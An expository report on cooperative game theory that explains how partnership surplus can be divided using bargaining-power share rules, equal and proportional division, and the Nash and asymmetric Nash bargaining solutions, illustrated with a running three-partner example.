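# Dividing the Surplus from a Partnership by Bargaining Power: Share Rules, Nash Bargaining and the Shapley Value

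## What do partners have to divide?

Surplus sharing is the problem of dividing what several parties gain by working together instead of apart. A firm and its workforce face it when they negotiate wages, as do two companies that set up a joint venture or three friends who open a restaurant. Guttentag (2019), in *Law and Surplus*, calls the search for fair and efficient ways of sharing "the surplus problem" and finds surplus throughout economic life. Game theorists have proposed many rules for dividing it. One of the simplest, the share rule, scores each party's bargaining power and splits the gain in proportion to the scores. The Nash bargaining solution is derived from axioms about bargaining, and the Shapley value is based on what each party adds to the groups it joins.

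In the smallest case, two parties earn nothing apart and one unit of money together. Lloyd Shapley (1967) used gloves to describe such cases in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*. One person owns a left glove and another owns a right glove. A pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worthless. The problem is to decide how much of the dollar comes from each glove.

The question has no answer, even with more information about the gloves. Writing about labour and nature in *The Principles of Political Economy*, John Stuart Mill argued that when an effect needs two conditions, it is "unmeaning" to credit so much of it to one and so much to the other. He compared this to asking which half of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting, or whether five or six contributes more to thirty. The same reasoning applies to business partners. The fact that production requires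 both gloves is consistent with a 50–50 split and with a 90–10 split.

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham show in *The Shapley Value* that partners cannot always divide what they earn by paying each party its marginal contribution, the amount by which a group's value rises when that party joins. If only the full group earns anything, and it earns $1, then every member's marginal contribution to the rest is $1. Two partners could claim $2 between them, and ten could claim $10, but there is only $1 to divide. The partners could scale the claims down until they fit, but choosing the scale is a further decision, and nothing about the gloves determines it.

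Equal division is the natural suggestion here, but it is a recommendation, not a finding. *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024) considers a pair of shoes worth more than twice a single shoe, and argues that the members should share the extra value evenly because no single member can claim it. Getting from this fact about production to a recommendation requires an unstated principle, roughly that people who look the same in the numbers should receive the same. The principle is reasonable when nothing else is known about the partners, but a partner who worked twice the hours, or who gave up a better job to join, would object that the numbers leave this out.

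### Coalitions and their values

When there are more than two parties, some may be able to do business without the others. A coalition is any group of the parties, from a single party to all of them. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total its members can earn together without anyone else. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Coalitional Game Theory*, take these totals as given and leave aside how the members coordinate or what each one does.

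Shapley reads v(S) more strictly, as the amount the coalition can be sure of winning whatever the outsiders do. But an outsider might be able to wreck a coalition's business only by ruining itself. Counting that threat in full would make v(S) too pessimistic, so Shapley requires that a threatener lose almost nothing by carrying out the worst threats. Where it would lose more, the analyst has to adjust the values first.

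A party's stand-alone value is the value of the coalition that contains only that party. The surplus is the value of the whole partnership minus the sum of the stand-alone values:

surplus = v(everyone) − [v(1) + v(2) + … + v(n)]

The main reason to set the stand-alone values aside before dividing is that a party who would receive less than it earns alone has no incentive to join. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, call payoffs individually rational if they give each party at least what it earns alone. Pant and Yu (2025), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, give a different reason, that everyone can see who produced the individual part. In their model of firms that cooperate and compete at once, each firm keeps the value of its own production, and the firms bargain only over the part that exists because they cooperate, which Pant and Yu call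 synergy.

A single number per coalition makes sense only if the members can divide it however they like. This is the assumption of transferable utility: value can move between parties one for one, as money can. The name misleads people, as Kaneko and Wooders point out, because what moves is money and nobody has to compare one person's happiness with another's. Their condition is that each person's utility has the form

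U(x, m) = u(x) + m

where x is the outcome and m is money received or paid. An extra unit of money then adds the same amount to a person's utility whatever the outcome and however much the person already holds. That is a fair approximation when the payments are small next to people's incomes, and a poor one when a payment would bankrupt someone.

The parties must also be free to pay each other. In an example from Kaneko and Wooders, three voters choose between two policies by majority vote. The first policy is worth 10 each to voters 1 and 2 and nothing to voter 3. The second is worth 15 to voter 3 and nothing to the others. If the voters can pay one another, they can adopt the first policy and divide its 20 units in any way, for instance 5, 5 and 10. If the law forbids such payments, the only possible results are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15), so the voters can choose a policy but have no surplus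 to divide.

A division is called efficient when the payoffs add up to the full value of the partnership. Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games* that a large team could divide everything it earns and still be wasteful, if two separate teams would earn more in total. The term is accurate when merging separate groups never lowers their total value, a property called superadditivity.

The glove owners are in a unanimity game, in which a specified group creates value only if all its members take part. Airiau's *Cooperative Games Lecture 7* defines this game for any group T by giving a coalition value 1 if it contains all of T, and 0 otherwise. Anyone outside T is a null player, whose arrival never changes a coalition's value. So the production facts in a unanimity game identify who is indispensable but don't distinguish among those members.

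### What economists mean by a partnership game

"Partnership game" usually means any game of joint production with shared proceeds. *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting* (Radner, 1986) defines it as a game in which all the players observe a result, such as output or profit, that depends on everyone's actions and on chance. *Repeated Partnership Game* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin) gives a simple version in which two partners choose efforts a₁ and a₂. Their project yields 1 with probability a₁ + a₂ (capped at 1), they split the result equally, and each bears a private cost that grows with the square of their effort.

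In that model the equal split is an assumption, and the interest lies in how hard the partners work under it. Surplus sharing turns this round by holding the amount fixed and looking for the split. A doctoral thesis by Legros (1989) has room for both problems: the owners of a partnership supply its inputs and decide together, and an "institution" defines how they share the output. (Writers on the weighted Shapley value also use "partnership" in a narrower technical sense, for a group whose smaller subgroups add nothing to outsiders.)

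### Three partners

The rest of this report uses one example, with the same numbers throughout, of three partners, A, B and C. Alone, A earns 60, B earns 30 and C earns nothing. The table lists what each coalition can earn and how much that exceeds the total its members would earn separately.

| Coalition | Value | Sum of stand-alone values | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 0 |
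| B | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 186 | 90 | 96 |
| A and C | 84 | 60 | 24 |
| B and C | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 240 | 90 | 150 |

The surplus is 240 − 90 = 150. Merging groups never lowers the total, so it makes sense for all three partners to work together, and the shares in an efficient division add up to exactly 240.

A and B gain 96 by working together without C. C earns nothing alone and adds nothing to B, but adds 24 to A. When C joins A and B, the total rises from 186 to 240, so C's marginal contribution is 54. The same calculation gives 156 for B and 210 for A when each is the last to join. The three figures sum to 420, well over the 240 available. This is the same problem as in the glove example, except that here the partners' contributions differ.

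The example also needs bargaining weights, which are positive numbers that express each party's bargaining power relative to the others'. The weights are 2 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so C is as strong a bargainer as A and twice as strong as B, even though C adds the least. The weights are a separate input and cannot be derived from the table. C may be strong because it can wait longest for a deal or negotiates better than the other two.

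### Contribution, power and desert

C's position is deliberately awkward, to separate three questions that people often confuse when they argue about shares: what a party adds, what it can extract, and what it deserves.

What a party adds depends only on the coalition values. There may be several defensible ways to measure it (C adds 0, 24 or 54, depending on who has already joined), but anyone with the table can calculate each one.

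How much a partner can extract depends on what the others will concede. Mill's account of land rent shows how this can differ from what the partner contributes. He argued that land commands a price because it is limited in quantity. Some economists had instead supposed that nature does more of the work in farming than in manufacturing, because farmers pay for the use of land while manufacturers pay nothing for air or the other powers of nature. Mill replied that if air were scarce and could be owned, its owners could charge rent for it too, even though it would do the same work as it does now.

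Shapley's glove market is a sharper example. Three people each own a right glove, two each own a left glove, and a pair sells for a dollar. Under pure price competition, the spare right glove drives the price of all right gloves to zero. But if two of the right-glove owners withdrew from the market, there would be a spare left glove instead. This would lose the group a dollar, because only one pair could be sold, but Shapley thought the threat credible enough to raise the price of right gloves. The owners would gain bargaining power from being able to withhold their gloves, even though what each glove adds to a pair would not change.

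Deciding what a partner deserves requires a moral premise, and neither the coalition values nor the weights contain one. What a partner deserves can differ greatly from what it contributes. In Shapley's example, a landlord who does no work owns a cornfield, and landless peasants farm it. Without the field the peasants grow nothing, so the landlord's marginal contribution to the whole group of peasants is the entire crop. Whether the landlord deserves a large share depends on what one thinks of the title to the land and of competing claims based on labour or need. Likewise, the figures would be identical whether C had worked the longest hours of the three or inherited whatever it brings.

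Each family of rules mainly addresses one of these questions. The Shapley value is based on contribution. The share rule is based on power. It takes the partners' weights as given, so it predicts the division well only if those weights measure leverage well. The asymmetric Nash solution, which is Nash's bargaining solution with unequal weights, also takes the weights as given, although Nash's axioms can also be read as a recommendation to an arbitrator. The core, the set of divisions under which no subgroup could earn more by leaving together, also concerns power, in this case the power of coalitions to refuse a division. Equal division usually addresses what partners deserve.

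Serrano sorts solutions into positive ones, which predict what will happen, and normative ones, which recommend what should happen. Serrano's example of a positive solution is the core and of a normative one the Shapley value, though Serrano grants that authors disagree about where each belongs. In 1967 Shapley described his own value as a measure of a player's expected marginal worth, called it a "fair division" solution, and observed that it gives some credit for bargaining power. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in the game.

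The Shapley value can be used without contradiction to measure what partners contribute, to judge what they deserve and to predict what they will get, but each use needs its own argument. Arithmetic shows that the value averages contributions. Calling the result deserved assumes that people deserve to be paid for what they add, and the landlord's case is an objection to that assumption. To treat the result as a prediction, one has to describe a way of bargaining that would lead to it.

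Power scores also mix what a partner adds with the leverage it has. Pant and Yu list what an analyst might consult when scoring a firm's bargaining power: its market position, how far others depend on it, its alternatives to a deal, and an estimate of its Shapley value. They offer the Shapley value only as a starting point, and it is a reasonable one because a partner whose departure would leave the others much worse off can usually ask for more. But it would be misleading for C, which would rank last of the three partners on what it adds but level with A on leverage.

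## How are bargaining-power scores turned into shares that add up to the whole?

Once every partner has a score, the share rule needs nothing beyond addition and division. Pant and Yu write β for a party's bargaining-power score and α for its share of the synergy, and set

αᵢ = βᵢ / (β₁ + β₂ + … + βₙ)

Every score must be positive. The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the shares add up to one whatever scores the analyst starts with, and the scores themselves can add up to anything. With w for the bargaining weights, a party's payoff under the share rule is

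payoff(i) = v(i) + [w(i) / (w(1) + w(2) + … + w(n))] × surplus

Pant and Yu's version replaces v(i) with the value that a firm produces by itself, adds what the firm owned beforehand and subtracts what it invests. They assume that the parties fix the shares by contract before anyone invests, as in a revenue-sharing agreement or a platform's terms of service.

Pant and Yu apply the formula to a platform provider and an app developer, whom they score 5 and 1 because the developer cannot do without the platform, while the platform has plenty of other developers. The platform's share of the synergy is 5/6, or 83.3%, and the developer's is 1/6, or 16.7%. In their model, a side that invests a produces a^0.75 by itself, and the two investments together add a synergy of 1.5 × √(a₁ × a₂). If each side invests one unit, each produces 1 by itself and the synergy is 1.5, of which the platform takes 1.25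 and the developer 0.25. The platform therefore receives 2.25 of the total 3.5, and the developer 1.25. This 64% to 36% split is much less unequal than five to one because the scores divide only the synergy.

The 83.3% figure is less exact than it looks. A platform score of 4 would have given 80%, and a score of 6 would have given 85.7%. Pant and Yu rate the scoring as one of the hardest steps in their method and the division as routine. They advise analysts to compare the resulting shares with real contracts and to revisit the scores if the two are far apart.

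A, B and C have weights of 2, 1 and 2, which sum to 5. The surplus is 150, so each unit of weight earns 30. A receives 60 + 60 = 120, B receives 30 + 30 = 60, and C receives 0 + 60 = 60. The three payoffs add up to 240.

Game theorists usually call this rule weighted surplus division. It can be derived by supposing that the partners join one at a time. Each newcomer keeps its stand-alone value and puts the rest of what it adds into a common pool, which the partners later divide by weight. If they join in the order A, B, C, then B adds 126, keeps 30 and puts in 96, and C adds 54 and puts in all of it. If they join in the order C, B, A, the pool stays empty until A adds 210, keeps 60 and puts in 150. The pool ends at 150 in every order. What the pairs can earn affects how much each partner puts in but not the total, so it doesn't affect the payoffs. If A and B could earn only 90 together instead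 of 186, the share rule would still give 120, 60 and 60.

### Equal and proportional division as choices of weights

Two older rules are special cases of the share rule. Equal surplus division gives every partner the same weight, and proportional division weights each partner by its stand-alone value.

| Rule | Weights of A, B, C | Shares of the surplus | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share rule with the power weights | 2, 1, 2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 120, 60, 60 |
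| Equal surplus division | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 110, 80, 50 |
| Proportional division | 60, 30, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 160, 80, 0 |

Proportional division gives each partner the same total whether the partners divide the surplus or the whole. A's stand-alone value is two thirds of the combined 90, so A receives two thirds of 240, which is 160. In the 1970s, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm called equal sharing "leftist" and proportional sharing "rightist".

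Unlike the other weights, the proportional weights change whenever the stand-alone values change. Suppose C finds work that would pay it 30 alone and the partnership still earns 240, so the surplus falls to 120. C's payoff rises by 18 with the power weights, from 60 to 78, and by 20 under equal division. Under proportional division it rises from 0 to 60, because the job raises both C's stand-alone value and C's share of the surplus. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether C's wage elsewhere is evidence of what C brings to this partnership.

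Some sensible rules don't correspond to any fixed set of weights. *Solidarity to achieve stability* (Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and colleagues, 2023) lists the equal and proportional rules alongside a "uniform gains" rule, which tops up whoever has least until that partner catches up with the next. With 240 to divide, this rule gives each of the three partners 80. With only 120, it gives A 60, B 30 and C 30, so C receives the entire surplus, and no single set of weights yields both results.

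Hervé Moulin, in an article of 1987 on equal and proportional division, looked for principles that would lead to these two rules and no others. He assumed that the partners differ only in what they could earn elsewhere, and used four axioms:

- Separability: the way any group divides what it receives depends only on that amount and on the group's own stand-alone values.
- No advantageous reallocation: no group can raise its combined payoff by shifting stand-alone earnings among its members.
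- Additivity: each partner's payoff is a linear function of the surplus.
- Path independence: the partners can divide the surplus in two instalments, counting the first as part of their stand-alone values when they divide the second, and end up where a single division would have put them.

Any three of the four leave only equal and proportional division. Any two leave an infinite family of compromises between them.

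The proportional rule is path independent. If the partners divide 60 of the surplus first, A gets 40 and B gets 20, which brings the partners' holdings to 100, 50 and 0. The remaining 90 then gives A another 60 and B another 30, so the final holdings are again 160, 80 and 0.

The ban on advantageous reallocation is the most practical of the four, since partners can often choose whose name the earnings appear under. A rule that weights partners by the square of their stand-alone values violates it. If A, B and C each earned 30 alone, each would get a third of the surplus, and A and C together would get 100 of it. If C first moved its 30 into A's name, the squares would be 3,600, 900 and 0, and A and C together would get 120. Under the proportional rule, the same move gains them nothing. Chun (1988), in *The proportional solution for rights problems*, also used this axiom to characterise the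 proportional rule. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2003) later recovered Chun's and Moulin's results as special cases of a general theorem on rules that groups cannot manipulate in this way. The class of such rules includes proportional division, equal division and any mixture of the two.

The power weights 2, 1 and 2 also pass all four of Moulin's tests. They do not depend on stand-alone values, so reallocating those values does not change them, and the gains grow linearly with the surplus. Moulin's theorem excludes unequal weights because he assumed that the partners differ only in their outside earnings, so it does not rule out a partner's claim to a larger weight for some other reason.

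Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency*, derive the proportional rule from two axioms about how payoffs change when the full partnership's value changes and every smaller coalition's value stays the same. The scaling axiom requires every payoff to double if the full partnership's value doubles. The baseline axiom requires each partner's payoff to fall by that partner's stand-alone value if the full partnership's value falls by the sum of the stand-alone values.

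These two axioms determine every payoff. Let x be what A receives out of 240. If the total falls by 90, to 150, A receives 150/240 of x, or 0.625x, under the scaling axiom and x − 60 under the baseline axiom. These amounts must be equal, so x is 160. The same steps give 80 for B and 0 for C.

With fixed power weights, the share rule fails the scaling axiom. If the total doubled to 480, the surplus would be 390, each unit of weight would be worth 78, and A would receive 216 instead of 240. The share rule does satisfy covariance, which requires that if A receives a private income of 10 in every coalition it could belong to, A's payoff rises by 10 and nobody else's changes. A's stand-alone value and the total both rise by 10, so the surplus stays at 150. Under proportional division, A's payoff would rise from 160 to 175 and B's would fall from 80 to 75, although nothing about B or the partners'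 joint work has changed. Partners who think only the surplus is up for division therefore have a strong reason to prefer weights that do not depend on outside income.

Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2019), in *Path monotonicity, consistency and axiomatizations of some weighted solutions*, also use covariance to derive weighted surplus division. They combine it with path monotonicity, by which the partners share any change in the total according to a fixed pattern, and with projection consistency, by which the remaining partners' shares stay the same when one partner leaves with its share and the rest divide what is left by the same rule. Suppose C leaves with its 60. A and B have 180 left to divide, of which 90 is surplus over what they earn alone. Dividing that surplus by their weights of 2 and 1 gives A 60 and B 30, so they end with 120 and 60 as before. The result depends on a particular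 view of what A and B could do without C, and the paper shows that a different view leads to the weighted Shapley value instead. Kongo (2019), in *Players' nullification and the weighted (surplus) division values*, also derives the weighted rules, starting from axioms for equal surplus division, loosening one into a qualitative form and slightly strengthening another.

Proportional division and the share rule both ignore what each pair of partners could produce together. Funaki and colleagues accept the criticism that the proportional rule cannot reflect which partners complement each other. They defend the rule because the values of intermediate coalitions, those with more than one partner but not all of them, are often expensive to find out, statistically noisy or hard to interpret. Three partners have only three such coalitions, but ten partners have 1,012, and nobody is likely to have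 reliable figures for all of them.

### What the scores have to measure

Multiplying every score by the same number does not change the shares, so weights of 20, 10 and 20 give the same shares as 2, 1 and 2. Adding the same number to every score does change them. Adding 1 to weights of 2, 1 and 2 gives 3, 2 and 3, so the shares become 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, and the payoffs become 116.25, 67.5 and 56.25. B gains 7.5 even though its position relative to the others has not changed.

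The scores must form a ratio scale, like weight in kilograms and unlike temperature in Celsius. Zero has to mean no bargaining power, and a score of 2 has to mean twice as much as a score of 1. Ratings from a questionnaire rarely meet this standard. If Pant and Yu's 5 and 1 were marks on a scale from one to five (they don't present them that way), an analyst could just as well relabel the scale from zero to four. The scores would then be 4 and 0, and the platform would take the whole synergy.

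The effect of adding a constant has an exact description. Shares of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375 are what the partners would get by dividing five eighths of the surplus according to the original weights and three eighths equally. In general, if the original scores sum to W and the analyst adds k to each of n scores, the fraction that the partners divide equally is

nk / (W + nk)

and it approaches one as k grows. Zou, van den Brink and Funaki (2024), in *On weighted-egalitarian values for cooperative games*, study this kind of mixture directly. In their simplest family each party receives

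b × weight × total + (1 − b) × total / n

where the weights already sum to one and b lies between 0 and 1. They divide the whole value of the partnership, not just the surplus, but the arithmetic of the shares is the same. They derive the family from axioms, so a mixture of power and equality is a defensible thing for partners to choose. Choosing it by accident, through the numbering of a questionnaire, is harder to defend.

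Because Zou and colleagues apply weights to the whole, their rule can also leave a partner worse off than it would be alone. With b = 1 and the power weights, A receives 96, B 48 and C 96. If A could earn 100 without the others, it would refuse to join. Giving each partner its stand-alone value first, then dividing only the surplus, prevents this whenever the surplus is positive.

Many formulas produce shares that add up to one, so the total doesn't show that the proportions are right. Squaring the weights, for example, gives 4, 1 and 4, and payoffs of about 126.7, 46.7 and 66.7. Zou and colleagues exclude squaring with an axiom that ties differences in pay between equally productive partners to the differences in their weights. If each share is instead proportional to e raised to the score, adding 1 to every score changes nothing, but doubling the scores raises A's share from about 0.42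 to 0.47 and cuts B's from 0.16 to 0.06. With simple division, doubling the scores changes nothing, but adding 1 to each changes the shares.

Simple division gives a partner with twice the score twice the gain, so an analyst has to ask how many times more power one partner has than another. One method for getting such ratios is the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare items in pairs. Pant and Yu recommend it for rating how much each goal matters to a firm, not for rating power.

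### When the membership changes

Suppose A and B are already partners. Their surplus is 96 and their weights sum to 3, so each unit of weight earns 32, and they receive 124 and 62. When C joins, the surplus rises to 150 but the weights sum to 5, so each unit earns only 30. A and B drop to 120 and 60 because C takes 60 of the surplus after adding only 54 to it.

Existing partners gain from a newcomer only if the surplus rises by more than the newcomer's weight times what each unit of weight already earns. For C, this threshold is 2 × 32 = 64. A and B would break even if they admitted C with a weight of about 1.69 instead of 2. This calculation doesn't determine what weight a newcomer can insist on, but it gives A and B a ceiling to argue for.

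When C enters, A loses twice as much as B, in line with their weights. C's entry could not have helped one of them while hurting the other, a property Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues call solidarity. They prove that a rule has this property exactly when it meets two conditions: nobody loses when the amount to divide grows, and when some members leave with their allotted payoffs, those who remain get the same as before. They also prove that if every possible group divides its earnings by a rule with this property, there is at least one stable way to sort people into groups.

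Béal, Rémila and Solal (2013) study when a partner's departure should leave the remaining partners' payoffs unchanged. One of their conditions concerns a partner so disruptive that any group containing that partner earns only the sum of its members' stand-alone values. While such a partner is present, someone else's departure should not change the payoffs of those who remain. Together with efficiency and a condition on how the partners affect one another's payoffs, this condition leads to equal surplus division. The power-weighted share rule also meets the disruptive-partner condition, since there is no surplus to divide before or after the departure.

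If partners recalculate everyone's share each time someone joins, a partner can lose money it already had. *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games* (2025) studies rules that forbid this when players arrive one by one. Its weighted sharing rules divide only the increase in value that each arrival brings, so nobody ever has to repay anything. Conversely, any rule that always pays out the full value and never takes money back must have this form.

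In the example, A and B would keep their 124 and 62, and the partners would divide only C's 54. By the usual weights, A and C would each get 21.6 of it and B 10.8, for final payoffs of 145.6 to A, 72.8 to B and 21.6 to C. But the payoffs now depend heavily on the order of arrival. If A and C had started together, they would have had 72 and 12. B would then add 156. B would keep 30 of that as its stand-alone value, and the partners would divide the other 126 by weight, leaving A with 122.4, B with 55.2 and C with 62.4. C receives nearly three times as much by arriving before B, so a rule that protects earlier partners from dilution also rewards joining early.

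Splitting one partner into two on paper can reduce the others' shares just as a new partner would. Suppose A splits its business into two companies that together would still earn 60 alone, and the analyst scores each of them 2. The weights now sum to 7, and A's two companies receive four sevenths of the surplus, about 85.7 instead of 60. B's and C's gains shrink to about 21.4 and 42.9. If the analyst had scored each company 1, nothing would have changed. Merging can have the opposite effect. If A and B sent a single negotiator whom the analyst scored 2, they would together receive 75 of the surplus instead of the 90 they would receive separately.

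A partner can also gain by splitting in two under equal surplus division, because the rule gives every partner the same share of the surplus. If A splits, there are four partners, and A's two companies together receive half the surplus, or 75 instead of 50. Proportional division prevents this gain because the stand-alone values of the two companies still add up to 60. Partners who use power scores can get the same protection by requiring that the scores of any successor companies add up to the original score. This requirement is fair only if the split leaves A's leverage unchanged. Sometimes it doesn't, because two companies that can each veto the deal are in a stronger position than one.

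### Zero scores and losses

Pant and Yu require positive scores, while Zou and colleagues allow zeros as long as the weights sum to one. A partner with zero weight gets only its stand-alone value and none of the surplus. With C's weight at zero, the payoffs are 160, 80 and 0. These match proportional division only because A's and B's power weights happen to be in the same ratio as their stand-alone values. C would gain nothing by joining, even though A and B need it to raise the total from 186 to 240. A zero score therefore makes sense only for a partner who would join without any gain.

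When every score is zero, the proportional rule gives no shares, because it would have to divide zero by zero. Replacing the zeros with tiny scores doesn't solve this, because the shares then depend on which tiny scores are chosen. Scores of 0.001 each give equal thirds, while scores of 0.002, 0.001 and 0.002 give 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. This is a serious limitation of proportional division, which Funaki and colleagues define only where the stand-alone values do not sum to zero. The rule therefore cannot divide the surplus between the owners of a left and a right glove, who each earn nothing alone.

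Partners may also want to give something to a member with no power. The mixtures of Zou and colleagues allow this because everyone receives a share of the equally divided part. Zou and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that people sometimes pay a member who adds nothing to any group. If the partners divided half the surplus equally and half by weights of 2, 1 and 0, C would receive 25.

A negative surplus raises a more basic problem, because the rule then assigns the largest losses to the strongest bargainers. This case arises only when a contract or a sunk investment holds the partners together, since otherwise they would separate. Suppose a bad year cuts the total from 240 to 60 while the stand-alone values of A, B and C stay at 60, 30 and 0. The surplus is −30, each unit of weight carries a loss of 6, and the payoffs are 48, 24 and −12. C, one of the two strongest bargainers, has to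 pay in 12, while B, the weakest, loses only 6.

Making the partner with the larger weight bear more of a loss makes sense if the weight represents a stake in the venture, such as a shareholding. Zou and colleagues seem to treat weights this way, since one of their axioms requires that, among equally productive parties, the one with the larger weight bears at least as much of any negative total. It makes little sense if the weight represents power, because a powerful partner would push losses on to the others. Giving each partner the average of the other partners' shares reverses the effect. The shares become 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the payoffs 51, 18 and −9. Zou and colleagues mention this rule in another context and find the reversal counterintuitive for gains, because it rewards weakness. Proportional division gives 40, 20 and 0 in the bad year, and it never makes a payoff negative as long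 as the total and the stand-alone values are not negative. Partners who might have to divide a loss would do well to agree on separate weights for it.

### Two repairs for payoffs that do not add up

Dividing scores by their sum is one example of adjusting a list of claims to fit the amount available. The obvious claim for each partner is what it adds. Pant and Yu use "added value", a term they take from Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff, for the extra value that firms create by acting jointly. In business strategy, the term more often means a single party's marginal contribution to the full group, which is the total with that party minus the total without it. For A, B and C, these contributions sum to 420, which is 180 more than the partnership earns.

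Funaki, Koriyama and Nakada (2026), in *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles*, compare the two usual ways to make claims add up to the amount available. The multiplicative repair scales every claim by the same factor, here 240/420. The additive repair subtracts the same amount from each, here 180/3 = 60. If the claims already add up, neither repair changes them.

| | A | B | C | Total |
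|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contributions | 210 | 156 | 54 | 420 |
| Scaled by 240/420 | 120 | 89.1 | 30.9 | 240 |
| Reduced by 60 each | 150 | 96 | −6 | 240 |

Scaling preserves the ratios between the claims, so A still gets almost four times as much as C, while equal deductions preserve the differences, so A still gets 156 more than C. Equal deductions also give C a negative share, so C would do better not to join. B receives more than under scaling because its deduction is 60 instead of 66.9. Choosing between the two methods means deciding whose shares should be reduced, and by how much, to remove the overlap in the claims. The coalition values alone don't settle that.

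Funaki, Koriyama and Nakada treat each repair as an operator, a procedure that turns any allocation rule into an efficient one, and look for axioms on the procedure. Parties whom the original rule treats alike must still be treated alike after the repair. If two original rules give a party the same amount and leave the same gap between the sum of the shares and the amount available, that party must end with the same payoff. Only the two repairs satisfy these axioms along with further conditions on how payoffs respond to changes in the game. They suggest thinking of the operator as the result of a negotiation in which the parties agree on a principle, find that the shares it gives don't add up to the amount available, and bargain over how to modify it.

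Their equal-treatment axiom excludes bargaining power. If the partners instead divided the excess of 180 by the power weights, A and C would each give up 72 and B 36, for payoffs of 138, 120 and −18. Calleja and Llerena Garrés also axiomatise this weighted form of the additive repair. Like sharing a loss by power, it has the odd result that C ends up worse off than with equal deductions because its weight is high.

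The choice between the repairs matters most when the gap is large. An older index, the Banzhaf value, averages a party's marginal contributions over all the coalitions it could join, weighting each coalition equally. A's contributions are 60, 156, 84 and 210, which average 127.5, while B and C average 85.5 and 19.5. These averages sum to 232.5, which is 7.5 short of the total. Adding 2.5 to each gives 130, 88 and 22, and scaling all three in proportion gives 131.6, 88.3 and 20.1. The two repairs give each party payoffs within 2 of each other.

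Scaling can also leave a partner with less than it earns alone, even though it looks like the safer repair in the table. Suppose a fourth party, D, joins the group. D earns 70 alone and adds exactly 70 to any coalition. The total is then 310 and the marginal contributions sum to 490, so scaling leaves D with 44.3. Subtracting an equal 45 from each contribution leaves D with 25 and raises C's share from −6 to 9. Both methods reduce D's share because the other three partners' contributions overlap, although D's contribution doesn't overlap with theirs.

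Subtracting the stand-alone values before scaling avoids this. Net of those values, the marginal contributions of A, B and C are 150, 126 and 54, and D's is 0. Scaling these down to sum to the surplus of 150 gives A, B and C gains of about 68.2, 57.3 and 24.5. Adding their stand-alone values back gives payoffs of 128.2, 87.3 and 24.5, and D keeps its 70. This is the share rule again, with each partner's net contribution as its weight. C gets 16% of the surplus instead of 40% because these weights measure what it adds rather than what it can extract.

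## When does the share rule agree with the Nash bargaining solution?

The share rule starts from a formula, whereas John Nash derived one from conditions that an agreement between rational bargainers should meet. Nash's method, extended to allow for unequal bargaining power, gives exactly the share rule if every party values money linearly, meaning that each extra unit is worth as much to it as the last. Otherwise, the two methods can divide the same sum quite differently.

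### Nash's problem and axioms

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can both gain by working together, and who can't affect each other without consent. He assumed that they are highly rational, know each other's tastes and are equally skilled at bargaining. Each person's utility function gives every outcome a number, so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. Preferences don't determine the zero or the unit of these numbers, which can be chosen freely, as with temperature scales. Nash set each person's zero at the outcome in which the two don't cooperate, and left the units arbitrary.

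Each possible agreement then corresponds to a pair of utility gains. Tossing a coin between two agreements also counts as an agreement, so the set of available pairs is convex: it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one pair from every such set. Nash's rule has to satisfy four conditions, of which the second follows from the way he set up utility:

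- Efficiency: no available agreement is better for both people than the chosen one. (This version does not require transferable utility.)
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one person's utility does not change which agreement the two reach.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one does not, it is still the choice.
- Symmetry: if the set of available pairs looks the same after the two people swap places, they gain equally.

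Only one rule meets all four conditions, and it picks the agreement with the largest product of the two gains. To prove this, take the point with the largest product and choose the units so that both gains equal 1 there. No available pair of gains then adds up to more than 2. If one did, every point on the line from (1, 1) to that pair would also be available, and the points close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So the set fits inside a larger, symmetric set in which gains add up to at most 2. Efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1) from the larger set. Removing the extra points leaves (1, 1) available, so by the third condition it is also the choice from the original set.

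Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, while Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. With the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 in utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball as well, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would be only 56.

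The answer changes if the utilities are amounts in dollars and Bill and Jack can pay each other. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so it now stays with Bill, and the total gain rises from 17 to 18. Bill pays Jack 5, and each gains 9. As Nash observed, bargainers who value money linearly and can pay each other end up with the same money profit, which is also what the share rule gives two parties with equal weights. The same method gives A, B and C a gain of 50 each, which is equal surplus division.

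### Dropping symmetry

Symmetry was Nash's way of expressing equal bargaining skill, so it is the natural condition to give up when skill or power differs. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the resulting family of solutions in 1972. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, then characterised it much more simply, by keeping all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. The asymmetric Nash solution is the agreement that maximises

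g(1)^w(1) × g(2)^w(2) × … × g(n)^w(n)

where g(i) is party i's gain over its disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if no agreement is ever reached, and w(i) is its bargaining weight. Equal weights give back Nash's original solution. Doubling all the weights squares the product and leaves the best agreement where it was, so only their ratios matter, as in the share rule.

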